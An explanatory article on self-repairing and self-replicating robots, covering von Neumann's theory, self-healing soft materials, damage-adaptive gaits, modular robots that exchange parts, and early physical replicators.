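# Self-repairing and self-replicating robots: resilience, growth and governance

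## What counts as self-repair and self-replication in a robot?

A self-repairing robot restores a function lost to damage without human help. A self-replicating robot builds a working copy of itself, alone or as part of a system of machines that copies itself as a whole. Engineers want self-repair mainly for machines in places no mechanic can reach. Self-replication offers a stock of machines that grows by its own work. Self-repair exists today in several limited forms, while self-replication exists only in part. Machines have assembled copies of themselves from prepared components, but none has made a whole copy from raw materials.

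Taylor and Dorin, in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, trace the idea of machines that reproduce to the late 1600s, when scholars were arguing over René Descartes's view that animals are machines. It first appeared as an objection to that view, since it seemed absurd that a machine could have offspring. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann developed the first proper theory in the late 1940s, and the first simple physical demonstrations followed in the 1950s.

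### Four levels of self-repair

A robot can repair itself by mending its material, adapting its behaviour, exchanging parts or making new ones, and each method requires more equipment than the one before.

A self-healing material repairs its own cuts. The cut faces of a robot's rubber skin, for example, may bond again chemically when they touch or are warmed, and the control system need not detect the damage. Healing skin does not repair other parts, such as a burnt-out motor.

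A robot can recover a function by changing its behaviour, without repairing the damage. For example, a six-legged robot with a broken leg can walk again by searching for a gait that works on the other five. In lectures from 1949, later edited by his colleague Arthur Burks and published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann treated this as the ordinary way for a complicated thing to survive. He argued that nobody can eliminate failures and that a designer can only arrange a machine so that most of them are not lethal. He called such arrangements "palliatives of failures, not cures". The computers of his day instead stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it by testing one half of the machine against the other, a method that fails once there are many faults. Organisms keep working despite faults, and he suspected that to do the same, a machine must be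 able to monitor and reorganise itself and have parts with considerable autonomy.

A robot that repairs itself by exchanging parts must be built from modules, which are standard units that can replace others of the same kind. It drops a failed module and fits a spare, so it can repair itself this way only while it has spares. *Self Assembly and Repair for In Situ Resource Utilization* (2026), a paper on construction in space, suggests that modularity may be the key capability for machines that assemble themselves, because interchangeable units can form many shapes without being changed.

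A robot that makes new parts avoids that limit, but it needs more equipment and information. To print a bracket and bolt it on, for example, it needs feedstock, tools, a drawing of the bracket and a way to fit it. One robot may well use several of these methods in turn, such as limping back on five legs and then receiving a replacement for the sixth.

### Copying from parts, copying from rock

Whether a machine "copies itself" depends heavily on what its surroundings supply. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, gives a deliberately trivial case. In a row of identical industrial robots, one works and each of the others lacks only a fuse. The working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. There are now two working robots, but the neighbour already had almost all of its organisation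 before the fuse was added. At the other extreme, the report describes a hypothetical machine that could build its copy from a hot gas of mixed atoms, given only energy.

Everything practical lies in between, so they treat replication as a matter of degree and suggest measuring its difficulty by the length of the shortest program that would carry it out. They estimate about a million bits for one of von Neumann's abstract machines, which works on a grid where every part is already in position, and at most about a trillion bits for a factory that starts from lunar soil. These are rough guesses from 1980, but they suggest that a machine that has to produce its parts could need a program up to about a million times as long as one that only has to put them in order.

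A robot can copy itself from ready-made parts, which is assembly, or from raw materials, which also requires mining, refining and manufacture. Von Neumann studied assembly. His imagined machine floats in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple component, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld or cut, and switches. He knew that the choice of parts matters. If they are as capable as whole organisms, nothing remains to explain, and if they are single atoms, the question becomes one of physics. He admitted that even with a sensible choice, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

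It also matters whether the thing being copied is a single robot or a group of machines. Taylor and Dorin describe a set of different machines that together build every machine in the set, although no member could build itself. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) describes a small mechanical system of this sort, with six types of machine that each perform one task, all assembled from five types of block. The NASA team's lunar factory was also collective, and was to grow from a 100-ton seed, the first set of machines that had to be delivered. A digging robot's inability to make another digging robot does not disqualify a collective system, provided the factory can make one.

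### Von Neumann's scheme

According to an old argument, a machine cannot build a copy of itself because it would need a full description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann, in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, answered with four components:

- **A, the constructor.** Given a description of any machine, A builds that machine from the parts floating around it.
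- **B, the copier.** Given a description, B produces a second one exactly like it, without acting on what it specifies.
- **C, the controller.** C switches A and B on in the right order and releases the result.
- **I, the description.** This works like a punched tape and consists of the same elementary parts as everything else.

The three machines together form D, so D = A + B + C, and I(D) is the tape that describes them. Once that tape is put into D, copying runs as follows.

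1. C starts A, which follows I(D) and builds a new D. The new machine has a slot for a tape, and the slot is empty.
2. C starts B, which duplicates I(D) mark by mark.
3. C inserts the duplicate into the empty slot and cuts the new machine loose.

There are now two machines, each of them D with I(D) inside, and both can begin again.

The regress never starts, because I(D) describes only D, not itself. The copier duplicates the tape for the offspring without needing a description of it. The tape therefore serves first as instructions to carry out and then as an object to copy. Von Neumann also specified A, B and C to work with any description before he wrote the one that refers to them, so "no vicious circle is involved". Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, liken the design to a huge Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego, where the kit can read, follow and copy the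 manual. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for the next cell.

A related objection is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as a car plant does when it makes cars. Von Neumann thought this was true only of machines below some threshold of complexity. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

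The scheme also helps with the open question of how to define self-replication. A page in a photocopier multiplies, but nobody calls it self-replicating. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026), a study of patterns on grids of cells that change by fixed rules, calls the current notion "highly informal" and proposes a more precise definition based on what happens when parts are altered or removed. In a self-replicator, a change to the description appears in the offspring, but a change to the machinery does not, because the offspring's machinery is built anew from the description. Removing the machinery stops the description from multiplying, whereas a photocopied page has no machinery of its own to remove. Doubrovinski proves that the definition excludes patterns that merely spread like an infection, but the claim that it includes von Neumann's own machine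 still depends on stated hypotheses.

### Closure and vitamin parts

Von Neumann's machine is supplied with its parts. For real machines, engineers consider closure, which is the share of the parts, materials, energy and information needed for a copy that the system can supply itself. A component that the system needs but cannot make is called a vitamin part, after the substances a body must get from food.

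The RepRap, an open-source desktop 3D printer, can print its own plastic pieces. Ellery (2016) points out in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that it cannot print the metal rods that stiffen it, the motors, the electronics or the sensors. Its owner buys those, along with the plastic and electricity, and assembles the new printer by hand. The plastic pieces count towards closure, and the motors are vitamins. Even if a RepRap printed brackets for a hundred more printers, the number of working printers would grow only as fast as its owner could get motors.

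Ellery therefore ranks nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue in the field. However, Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, count dependence on a "vitamin", an input the machine cannot make itself, among the safeguards, since a machine without it cannot multiply in the wild.

### Where repair meets copying

A robot needs parts, energy and some record of where the parts go, whether it is replacing a worn motor or building a copy of itself. If it made every replacement itself and replaced its whole body one part at a time, it would have manufactured and installed a complete set of its own components. Those components would have formed a second robot if they had been assembled separately.

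Self-repair and self-replication are closely related but distinct. During a repair, the rest of the body holds things in place and keeps running, whereas a copy has to be built from scratch, given its instructions and started. Repair, however, requires diagnosis. Freitas and Gilbreath describe how a machine could inspect its own structure, compare it with a stored description and, in some cases, correct the difference. The stored description also matters for replication, because a robot that copied itself by examining its present body would pass on its damage, which it could avoid by working from an intact plan.

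A machine can be able to replicate itself without being able to repair itself. Von Neumann's grid-based design can build a duplicate, but Freitas and Gilbreath note that it cannot determine what state an arbitrary cell is in, which severely limits any attempt to repair itself or another machine. Taylor and Dorin add that he left out fuel and self-maintenance, so outside damage would easily wreck the machine. These omissions do not matter in a theoretical design, but a physical robot has to stay in working order for as long as a copy takes, which could be months, and without repair it may never finish one. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), a physics paper, includes maintenance in its concept of a universal constructor, a machine that can build whatever it has instructions for and must provide its own power, raw materials and maintenance.

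### Doubling, and what Dyson saw in it

If each machine builds one copy in a fixed time and both then carry on, the population doubles at regular intervals. The interval is the doubling time, T. Starting from N0 machines, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

A population that starts with one machine and doubles every year reaches 2^10 = 1,024 machines after ten years, half of them added in the final year.

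The formula assumes that no machine breaks, that parts and energy never run short, and that every parent remains able to copy. The last condition fails in the 1949 version of von Neumann's scheme, where the copier makes two tapes, the constructor uses one up and the offspring takes the other. The parent is left without a plan, so only one machine can reproduce at any time. Burks observes in his notes to *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that a third tape fixes this.

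When the conditions do hold, self-replication greatly reduces the cost per kilogram of putting factories on the Moon. Ellery assumes that landing cargo there costs $2 million per kilogram, so a one-tonne seed factory would cost $2 billion to land. Spread over a thousand copies, that comes to $2,000 per kilogram, and over a million copies, $2. Any vitamin parts, which the factory can't make itself, would still cost $2 million per kilogram to land.

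Software copies itself in seconds onto hardware that already exists, whereas a robot has to build the hardware.

In his 1972 lecture *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" which, with the right program, would grow through its descendants into an industrial complex able to do economic work on any scale. It could build cities and power stations, launch spaceships "or raise chickens". Dyson thought that wise use of the technology would quickly relieve all of humanity's purely economic difficulties, in rich and poor countries alike, but that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Freitas and Merkle count him among the earliest scientists to voice that concern. He gave the talk, the third J.D. Bernal Lecture, at Birkbeck College in London on 16 May.

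Dyson expected people to restrict such machines on Earth. The machines might gather minerals from the oceans, but he thought people might prefer corals and oysters, which would do the job more quietly. He thought the machines belonged on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they would "feed upon sunlight and rock" and need no other raw material. He simply assumed this complete closure, and also that the programs would "remain always under human control". If the second assumption failed, the result would be runaway replication, meaning copying that continues against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

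## How do robots recover from damage?

Engineers have built robots that recover from damage by healing their material, by moving differently or by exchanging parts. Nearly all demonstrations so far have taken place in laboratories, and in many of them people did part of the work.

### Materials that close their own cuts

Soft robots have bodies made of rubbery polymers such as silicone, and many move by pumping air or liquid into internal chambers. They can handle fragile objects and work safely next to people, but sharp objects cut them easily, and a punctured chamber leaks.

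Rubber consists of long chain molecules with chemical cross-links between them. A cut in ordinary rubber breaks these links permanently. In a self-healing rubber the links are reversible, so broken ends can bond again. Some are hydrogen bonds, which are weak but re-form quickly. Stronger links include disulfide bonds, which join two sulphur atoms and in some materials can exchange atoms with each other at room temperature, and Diels–Alder bonds, which open when heated and close again on cooling. When the two faces of a fresh cut touch, loose chain ends drift across the boundary and bond with ends on the other side. Warmth speeds this up because the chains move more freely.

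The heat and time needed for healing vary widely. In *Self-Healing and Reprocessable Soft Robots Using 3D Digital Light Printing*, Yuan, Qin and colleagues (2025) punctured their printed grippers and crawling robots, cut them in half and left them to heal for a day. The table compares their results with those they collected from earlier work.

| Robot or part | Reversible bond | Heat and time | Recovery |
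|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, grippers and actuators | Diels–Alder | Up to 80 °C, over 24 hours | Healed cuts up to 9.5 mm long |
| Finger with a built-in heater | Diels–Alder | 90 °C, 15 minutes | Almost full |
| Similar devices without heating | Diels–Alder | 25 °C, 14 days | 97% |
| Crawling robot | Imine | Room temperature for 24 hours, or 70 °C for 1 hour | 89.6% |
| Printed gripper | Vinylogous urethane | Room temperature, 24 hours | 94.5% |
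| Printed crawling robot | Vinylogous urethane | Room temperature, 24 hours | 87.5% |

The percentages are only loosely comparable, because some measure a sample of material and others the performance of a whole robot. Polymers that heal without a trigger are generally very soft, according to *Toward Autonomous Self-Healing in Soft Robotics* (Kashef Tabrizian, Terryn and Vanderborght, 2025). Stiffer polymers, which let a robot exert larger forces, usually need a stimulus such as heat or light.

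A soft robot from Cornell University could detect damage and heal itself. *Autonomous self-healing optical sensors for damage intelligent soft-bodied systems* (Bai, Kim and Shepherd, 2022) describes its sensors, which are light guides moulded from a transparent polyurethane rubber with both hydrogen and disulfide bonds. Each guide has a small lamp at one end and a light detector at the other. A cut blocks the light, so the signal drops. The signal returns as soon as the cut faces touch, well before the rubber regains its strength.

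Before damage, the rubber could stretch by 1,150% without breaking. After a cut and one minute of healing at room temperature, it could stretch by 23%, and after an hour by about 100%, roughly a tenth of the original. Waiting 24 days did not improve this further, but an hour at 80 °C restored 84%. A version with shorter chains regained 77% in a day at room temperature, but it was less elastic. The researchers chose the more elastic version because their robot needed to stretch by less than 100%.

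The robot had four legs and a flexible middle, all driven by air, and each of these five sections had a light guide. In one test the researchers stabbed a leg six times with a knife while it was bending about once a second. Whenever the signal fell below a fifth of its normal level, the controller stopped the leg so that it could heal. The rests grew longer over the first three stabs but lasted only a minute after each of the last three. After the sixth stab the leg still bent almost as far as before, and its sensor still worked. In another test the robot rested for three minutes after a cut and then turned away from the injured side.

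Only the light guides contained the healing rubber. The air chambers were silicone, covered in a layer of silicone and aramid fibre that sticks to itself around a puncture and keeps tears from spreading. The chambers still leaked, so the researchers raised the air pressure by hand after each stab. They also turned up the sensor's amplification by hand, though they say a controller could do both. The robot moved less well after cuts to all four legs, because its five sections shared one air supply.

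Cuts outside a laboratory are rougher and dirtier. Bai and colleagues sawed through some samples by hand, and these regained 9% of their original stretch in an hour at room temperature, almost as much as cleanly cut ones. Samples that had spent ten minutes in tap water regained about 6%. They warn that debris or chemicals on the cut faces could prevent healing, since the faces have to touch.

Kashef Tabrizian and colleagues describe five steps in a robot's recovery: detecting the damage, cleaning it, closing it, healing the material and checking the result. In most cases people still have to help. A small cut in rubber springs shut, but a wide gap does not, and a synthetic polymer cannot grow new material to fill it. Their review describes an actuator with built-in wires of shape-memory alloy, a metal that returns to a preset shape when warmed. An electric current makes the wires contract,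 pulling the gap shut, and also heats the rubber. A crawling robot used its own air-driven muscles to close gaps of up to 1.6 mm. Delay can also be a problem, because loose chain ends may bond with neighbours on their own side of the cut. Bai and colleagues found little sign of this in their rubber, which healed about as well after a 48-hour delay in air as after five minutes.

Krings, McManigal and Markvicka (2025), in *Intelligent Self-Healing Artificial Muscle*, used the damage itself to switch on the repair. Their muscle, built at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, is a row of water-filled silicone chambers on a layer of meltable plastic. Beneath the plastic lies a skin containing droplets of liquid metal. The skin is an electrical insulator until something punctures it, when metal from the droplets joins into a conducting path between sensing lines. The repair then takes three steps:

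1. A small test voltage shows which lines the new path connects, and so roughly where the hole is.
2. A current of half an ampere heats the path to over 210 °C. The plastic melts and seals the hole in about two minutes.
3. A stronger current breaks the path, so the skin can register the next puncture.

The repaired muscle held water under pressure again. The researchers reset separate samples of the skin six times, but they do not yet know how many rounds of damage and healing a complete muscle can survive.

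### Finding another way to move

A robot with a broken leg has to find a new gait quickly, because every trial uses energy and risks further harm. The computer scientist Josh Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not be expected to try hundreds of thousands of movements, since it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

In 2006 Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell demonstrated a four-legged robot that inferred the shape of its own body from the effects of its movements. It had eight motorised joints, each with a sensor, and two tilt sensors.

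1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. The program generated 15 simulated bodies and adjusted them until they would have tilted in much the same way.
3. It searched for a movement on which the simulated bodies disagreed most about the resulting tilt. The robot made that movement, which showed which of the bodies were wrong.
4. After 16 rounds of modelling and movement, the program took the most accurate body and searched in simulation for a way to walk. The robot then used that gait.

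When the robot lost the lower part of one leg, the program resumed from its best existing model and inferred that the leg had become shorter. Its estimate of the remaining length, which was 9.7 cm, was off by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for two versions that chose movements at random. The program then found a new gait that moved the robot forward.

Choosing informative movements helped, but the method was unreliable. Before the damage, the program found the correct arrangement of limbs in only 13 of 30 runs, compared with seven and eight for the two random versions. After the damage, it could change only the lengths of the simulated limbs, so it could not have represented other kinds of damage, such as a jammed joint.

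The six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) searched for a gait that still worked without first diagnosing the damage. It guided the search with a map prepared before the damage.

Each gait had 36 parameters, far too many to search on a damaged robot, so the researchers built a map that classified gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, at five levels from none to all. Six legs give 5^6 = 15,625 possible combinations. A program simulated millions of gaits on an intact robot and stored the fastest it found for each combination, which filled about 13,000 places on the map.

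When the robot's performance dropped, it used the map in a loop:

1. The program chose a gait with a high predicted speed, while giving some preference to kinds of gait about which it was still uncertain.
2. The robot tried the gait for a few seconds and estimated its speed with a depth camera.
3. The program corrected its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. It did so with a Gaussian process, a statistical model which here assumes that similar gaits have similar speeds.
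4. The search ended when a tested gait reached more than 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

One bad result therefore lowered the predictions for a whole family of gaits. When the middle left leg was missing, for instance, the search ended among gaits that hardly used that leg. The table compares the median speeds of the gaits the robot found with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

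| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg tip | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the shortened, unpowered and missing legs, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight trials. The researchers also tried the method on an eight-jointed robot arm. For each of 14 kinds of damage, the arm found a way to reach its target in under two minutes. Without the prepared map, a standard version of the same statistical search, run on all 36 numbers, found no working gait.

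A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), criticises such methods for requiring heavy computation and failing on unknown, changing terrain. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) identifies a more general trade-off: methods that adapt the robot's behaviour directly often rely on the damaged robot still moving much like the simulated intact one, while self-models can handle larger changes but need more data. The example of the walking robot with two missing legs suggests that the resemblance need not be very close, though that robot lost almost half its speed.

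### Training for damage in advance

In recent work, researchers mostly train four-legged robots to handle damage before it occurs, as *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes. They use reinforcement learning, in which a control program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They include faults in the simulated training so that the finished controller can respond to a failed motor without stopping to experiment.

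In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for Kyon, a 68 kg robot at the Italian Institute of Technology. They simulated weakened motors by multiplying the turning force by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 means the joint swings freely.

The training used two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimated how well the robot was doing, using full information that included which joints had failed. The actor controlled the robot using a short history of readings such as joint angles and body rotation, with no direct information about faults. Part of the training rewarded the actor for compressing that history into the same internal summary that the critic derived from the full information, so the actor learned to infer a fault from the way the robot was moving. The real robot needs only the actor,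 which updates its commands 50 times a second.

The actor also controls how often the robot steps. Small robots can often compensate for a weak leg with quick corrective steps, but heavy ones cannot step as fast and have less spare motor power. Gravina and colleagues tested the real robot only on flat ground. They tested uneven terrain in simulation, where they gave the controller the height of the ground around each foot. A working robot would have to measure this with cameras or laser scanners.

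Other researchers have trained robots for more severe failures. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes separate control policies for different faults, including the loss of both hind legs, which forces the robot to drag its body. The researchers tested the policies in simulation and on a real robot. *FT-WBC* (2026) covers walking robots that carry an arm. The arm's weight shifts the robot's balance and its reach depends on the body's posture, so a failed leg motor can prevent the arm from doing its task even if the robot stays upright.

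These controllers react much faster than a robot that needs a minute of trials, but their training covers only the kinds of fault chosen for simulation. *FT-WBC* notes that even the broader earlier methods worked within predefined fault settings. Cully's robot needed no list of injuries, so its slower search may still be useful for unexpected damage.

Self-models have also improved. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) built a self-model of a real six-jointed arm from camera images, joint readings and a few measured positions of the arm's tip, without using the manufacturer's design files. Half of its predictions of the tip's position were within 6.4 mm, whereas the equivalent figure for a standard model, after calibration, was 11.7 mm. They demonstrated the approach on reaching, pick-and-place and simulated walking. A damaged robot would have to collect new observations and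 refit such a model before using it.

That could be difficult in the field. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that an earlier camera-based method relied on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and introduces a way to remove noise and pick out the robot in cluttered scenes. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid learned a model of its body while people and other robots were in view. Its program compared the robot's heading and 29 joint angles with each visible body to find the match. But the camera was fixed in place outside the robot, and a lone robot on another planet would have no such view of itself.

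### Exchanging parts: the Truss Link

A robot that adapts to damage by changing its behaviour still has fewer working parts, but a modular robot can replace what it has lost. In *Robot Metabolism*, a study led from Columbia University and published in *Science Advances* in July 2025, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that add modules from their surroundings and shed failed ones. They call this process robot metabolism and set two conditions for it. First, the robot may receive only energy and material, and the material must be robots or their parts. Second, the only outside machinery that may help it grow is other robots made of the same components.

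The module is a motorised bar called a Truss Link. It weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 cm. Each link contains batteries, a small computer with Wi-Fi, and two motors that lengthen and shorten it. Each end has a magnetic ball that rotates freely, so links can join at many angles without precise alignment. To detach, a link contracts fully, which draws the magnet back inside its shell and weakens the pull. The links do not pass power or data to each other.

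A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but several together can do more. In the main experiment, seven links grew into a three-dimensional robot on a carpeted course 3.9 metres long:

1. Three links joined to form a triangle, and three others formed a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle and the star joined to form a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
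4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

With the stick, the tetrahedron moved 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope because its steps were quicker. Each step took 16 seconds instead of 36, though it covered about 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27. The robot was also less steady with the stick and tended to veer off its path.

To fold the links into a tetrahedron, a human operator had to learn to control the loose tail while the researchers adjusted the course over 37 attempts. The first success came on the sixth try after the final adjustment. To see how often the shapes would form by chance, the team ran 2,000 simulations with random commands, each lasting 20 simulated minutes. A diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of them, partly because of where the links started, but no tetrahedron formed. The researchers argue that more runs would eventually have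 produced one, so links could "grow" even with random commands. Their evidence is weak because the physical successes depended on an operator who was aiming for that shape and improving with practice.

### Recovery after a fall and a lost link

In one of two further experiments on damage, Wyder and colleagues let assembled robots crawl off a 30 cm ledge. The magnetic joints come apart on impact, which helps protect the links, and the researchers kept the drop low to avoid breaking any. The task was to restore the robot's shape rather than repair a broken component.

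The triangle often survived the fall intact. Once, a joint opened, and the links stretched until they met again. A star came apart completely and re-formed after its links rolled close together. A diamond split into a star lying on top of a triangle. The star crawled off and reattached one corner, then reattached another after four minutes of manoeuvring. Several other attempts failed, and in some, links flew down the ramp or rolled out of reach. The study gives examples of success for each shape but no overall success rate.

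In the other experiment, a tetrahedral robot replaced the link it used as a walking stick. Each Truss Link is programmed to contract and detach when its battery runs low. The tetrahedron first took hold of a fresh link with one corner. Its old walking stick then contracted, dropped off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the new link after a little over three minutes and was walking with it about three minutes later.

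Replacing the link comes closest to ordinary repair, but it depended on favourable conditions. The new link lay nearby, the robot needed the slope to pick it up, and the old link still had enough power to detach itself. A link with a completely flat battery or a seized motor could not contract, so it would probably have stayed attached.

The team also tested whether one robot could help assemble another. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform above a star and a triangle joined at one corner. It lowered its stick through a gap, lifted that corner and held it while the star's two free ends crawled towards the triangle's other corners. Once they connected, the new tetrahedron dropped down and crawled away, about ten minutes after the start. The researchers tried various arrangements over 61 trials. With the final setup, three of ten attempts produced a tetrahedron. Failures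 often came from operator mistakes, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections.

In all the physical experiments, a person operated the robots by keyboard, either moving selected links or starting prepared sequences, such as crawling or toppling. These sequences ran without correcting for errors. The links had no cameras or other sensors for finding one another. The robots could take in and discard parts, but the operator had to recognise the problem, find the spare and plan the repair. Wyder and colleagues hope to automate this with machine learning, but their simulator was too slow to train such controllers.

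Each link also cost more than $200 in materials, or over $1,400 for the seven-link robot. Wyder and colleagues used ready-made components so that others could copy the design easily, and they have put the hardware plans and software online. Custom motors and circuits could make the links smaller and add sensors, but would raise the cost per link. The researchers think cheap mass production will have to wait until someone shows that the technology can make money.

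Lipson, who also worked on the self-modelling robot of 2006, argues in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* that such machines are needed because people are coming to depend on robots but cannot be relied on to do all the maintenance. Wyder expects the first uses to be specialised, such as disaster recovery and space exploration.

### Battery swaps and servicing by other robots

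Some working robots already replace their own batteries. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech presented Walker S2, a humanoid that can swap its battery for a charged one at a charging station in about three minutes. It carries two batteries, so one can power the robot while it changes the other. The robot does this to restore power rather than to repair itself, but the same movements could replace a faulty battery if the other still worked.

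Robots have also serviced other machines in orbit. In February 2020 Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicle-1, an uncrewed spacecraft, docked with Intelsat 901, a communications satellite that was running low on fuel. It stayed attached and used its own engines to keep the satellite in position. This restored the satellite's ability to manoeuvre without replacing any of its parts.

None of these methods mends a burnt-out motor, a failed chip or a worn-out battery. The Cornell robot could heal its rubber but not its lamps, light detectors or air valves. Cully's robot walked again with its leg still broken. The Columbia tetrahedron discarded a whole link, with two motors and a computer inside, because its batteries were low. A robot with such a failed component needs a spare, which people have to supply because no machine can yet make all of its own parts.

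## How close have machines come to copying themselves?

Machines have assembled working copies of themselves since the 1950s, but people made all the parts. Those parts have ranged from plywood blocks to robotic modules and living cells. The more capable the parts are, the less the machine has to do.

### Blocks on a shaken track

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, reported the first known physical replicator in 1957, according to Freitas and Merkle. It used two kinds of block, A and B, cut from plywood or hard rubber. The blocks slid along a track but could not pass each other. When someone shook the track, loose blocks bumped together without joining. But if the track also held an A and a B already hooked together, the collisions made loose blocks hook up in the same order, whether AB or BA.

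The pair therefore passed on one bit of information, the order of its two units. To exclude ordinary physical and chemical chain reactions, the Penroses required that the same units be able to form more than one design and that only the design already present multiply. They called the first example of that design the seed.

Lionel Penrose went on to build a replicator that could move about on a flat surface. Each machine was a pair of columns held together by two hooks, and each column was a stack of five blocks fitted with levers, springs and ratchets. Loose columns lay scattered around the seed, and shaking moved everything about. Copying then took three steps:

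1. A loose column hooked onto the seed. This released one of the seed's two hooks and set a blocking device that let only one more column join.
2. A fourth column joined the group of three and released the second hook.
3. The group came apart in the middle, leaving two pairs.

Each new pair contained one old column and one new one, so the original pair did not survive intact, which the Penroses' rules allowed. Shaking provided the energy, and the time per copy depended on chance collisions. Copying could continue as long as loose columns remained, but each column already had all its mechanisms in place. In 1962 the computer scientist Edward Moore built an exact copy of the simplest model and found that it worked reasonably well.

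In 2005 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did something similar with electronic blocks. They wanted a machine that could copy itself from parts that arrived at random, as a living cell does when it copies its DNA (*Machines making other machines*, 2005). The machine was a chain of blocks in a particular order, joined by powered hooks, so a growing copy had to keep the right block and reject a wrong one. Penrose's blocks were selective because of their shape, but the MIT blocks relied on electronics, which the machine could not make.

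### A robot built from four subsystems

Gregory Chirikjian, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, began with student projects. In a 2002 course, eight groups each designed a robot that could assemble a copy of itself from a complete set of components. Freitas and Merkle explain that the rules rewarded designs with many simple subsystems over designs with a few complicated ones. The students built the robots from LEGO kits and steered them by remote control, which let them concentrate on the mechanics.

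Chirikjian's student Jackrit Suthakorn then removed the human driver. With help from Andrew Cushing, a local high-school student, he built a small tracked robot in 2002 and 2003 that consisted of four subsystems: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. A second set of the same four lay at known places on a surface measuring two metres by three, marked with blue lines and silver spots. Freitas and Merkle reproduce the whole procedure, which comes down to this:

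1. The robot followed a line to the right tread and gripped it.
2. It followed another line to a silver spot, where the new robot's controller was waiting, and pushed the tread into place. Magnets and shaped blocks helped the parts line up.
3. It fetched the left tread, and then the gripper and sensors, in the same way.
4. It drove back to the start, ready to make another copy. Twenty seconds after completion, the new robot switched itself on and followed.

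Each copy took 135 seconds. In a few of more than 20 trials, the robot had slight trouble gripping a part that someone had placed badly, but small errors of position usually did not matter. The copies could also make copies. The NASA study of 1980 had recommended this "fertility test" for a first demonstration, since a machine has not really reproduced itself if its copies cannot reproduce. Suthakorn believed that the prototype was the world's first fully functional autonomous self-replicating robot.

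The short copying time is less impressive than it sounds because people must first build the subsystems and set them out in the right places. If every robot kept copying and had enough space, one robot could become 1,024 in under half an hour, but that would take 4,092 subsystems. None of the robot's steps copied a program, so each new controller must have arrived already programmed.

The Johns Hopkins group recognised that gap. Students in the spring 2003 course had to build a robot arm whose control circuit and program could both be replicated. The circuit consisted of LEGO pieces with transistors, resistors and capacitors inside, and the program was a row of LEGO pieces representing 10 to 100 bits. The copies then had to work the arm as the originals had. In *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection*, Suthakorn and Chirikjian approached the same problem by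 having a robot inspect a circuit instead of following von Neumann's scheme. They noted that nobody had ever built his universal constructor as a physical robot.

In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) raised the number of subsystems from four to six and placed them in a partly structured environment. The initial robot assembled them into an exact working replica. The two extra subsystems gave the robot somewhat more to do, but it still needed each subsystem to be complete when it received it.

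### Cubes that stack themselves

In 2005, a year before their self-modelling robot, Zykov, Lipson and colleagues at Cornell built a machine from identical cubes, which they described in the *Nature* paper *Self-Reproducing Machines*. Each cube was split diagonally into two halves that could swivel, so a stack of cubes could bend. Electromagnets on the faces let cubes grip and release one another, and every cube contained the complete program for copying.

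One self-copying robot was a stack of four cubes. To copy itself, it bent over and set its top cube on the table as the base of a new stack, then added more cubes that people had placed at "feeding" stations. The original could not reach over a stack as tall as itself, so the unfinished copy had to bend and help with its own construction. The process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. Plates in the floor supplied power, and the robot used sensors to detect when a cube had attached.

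The Cornell robot had to do less than the Johns Hopkins robot, since each of its parts was already a small robot with a motor, a computer and a program. But it showed that a machine could copy itself using only one kind of module, which might make larger robots possible without a new design for each part. Lipson thought robots with more cubes would be difficult to make in practice, and even with four the team had to work to stop the stack from toppling. The researchers said the machine had no practical use in that form, but that it would be fairly easy to add modules with a gripper or a camera.

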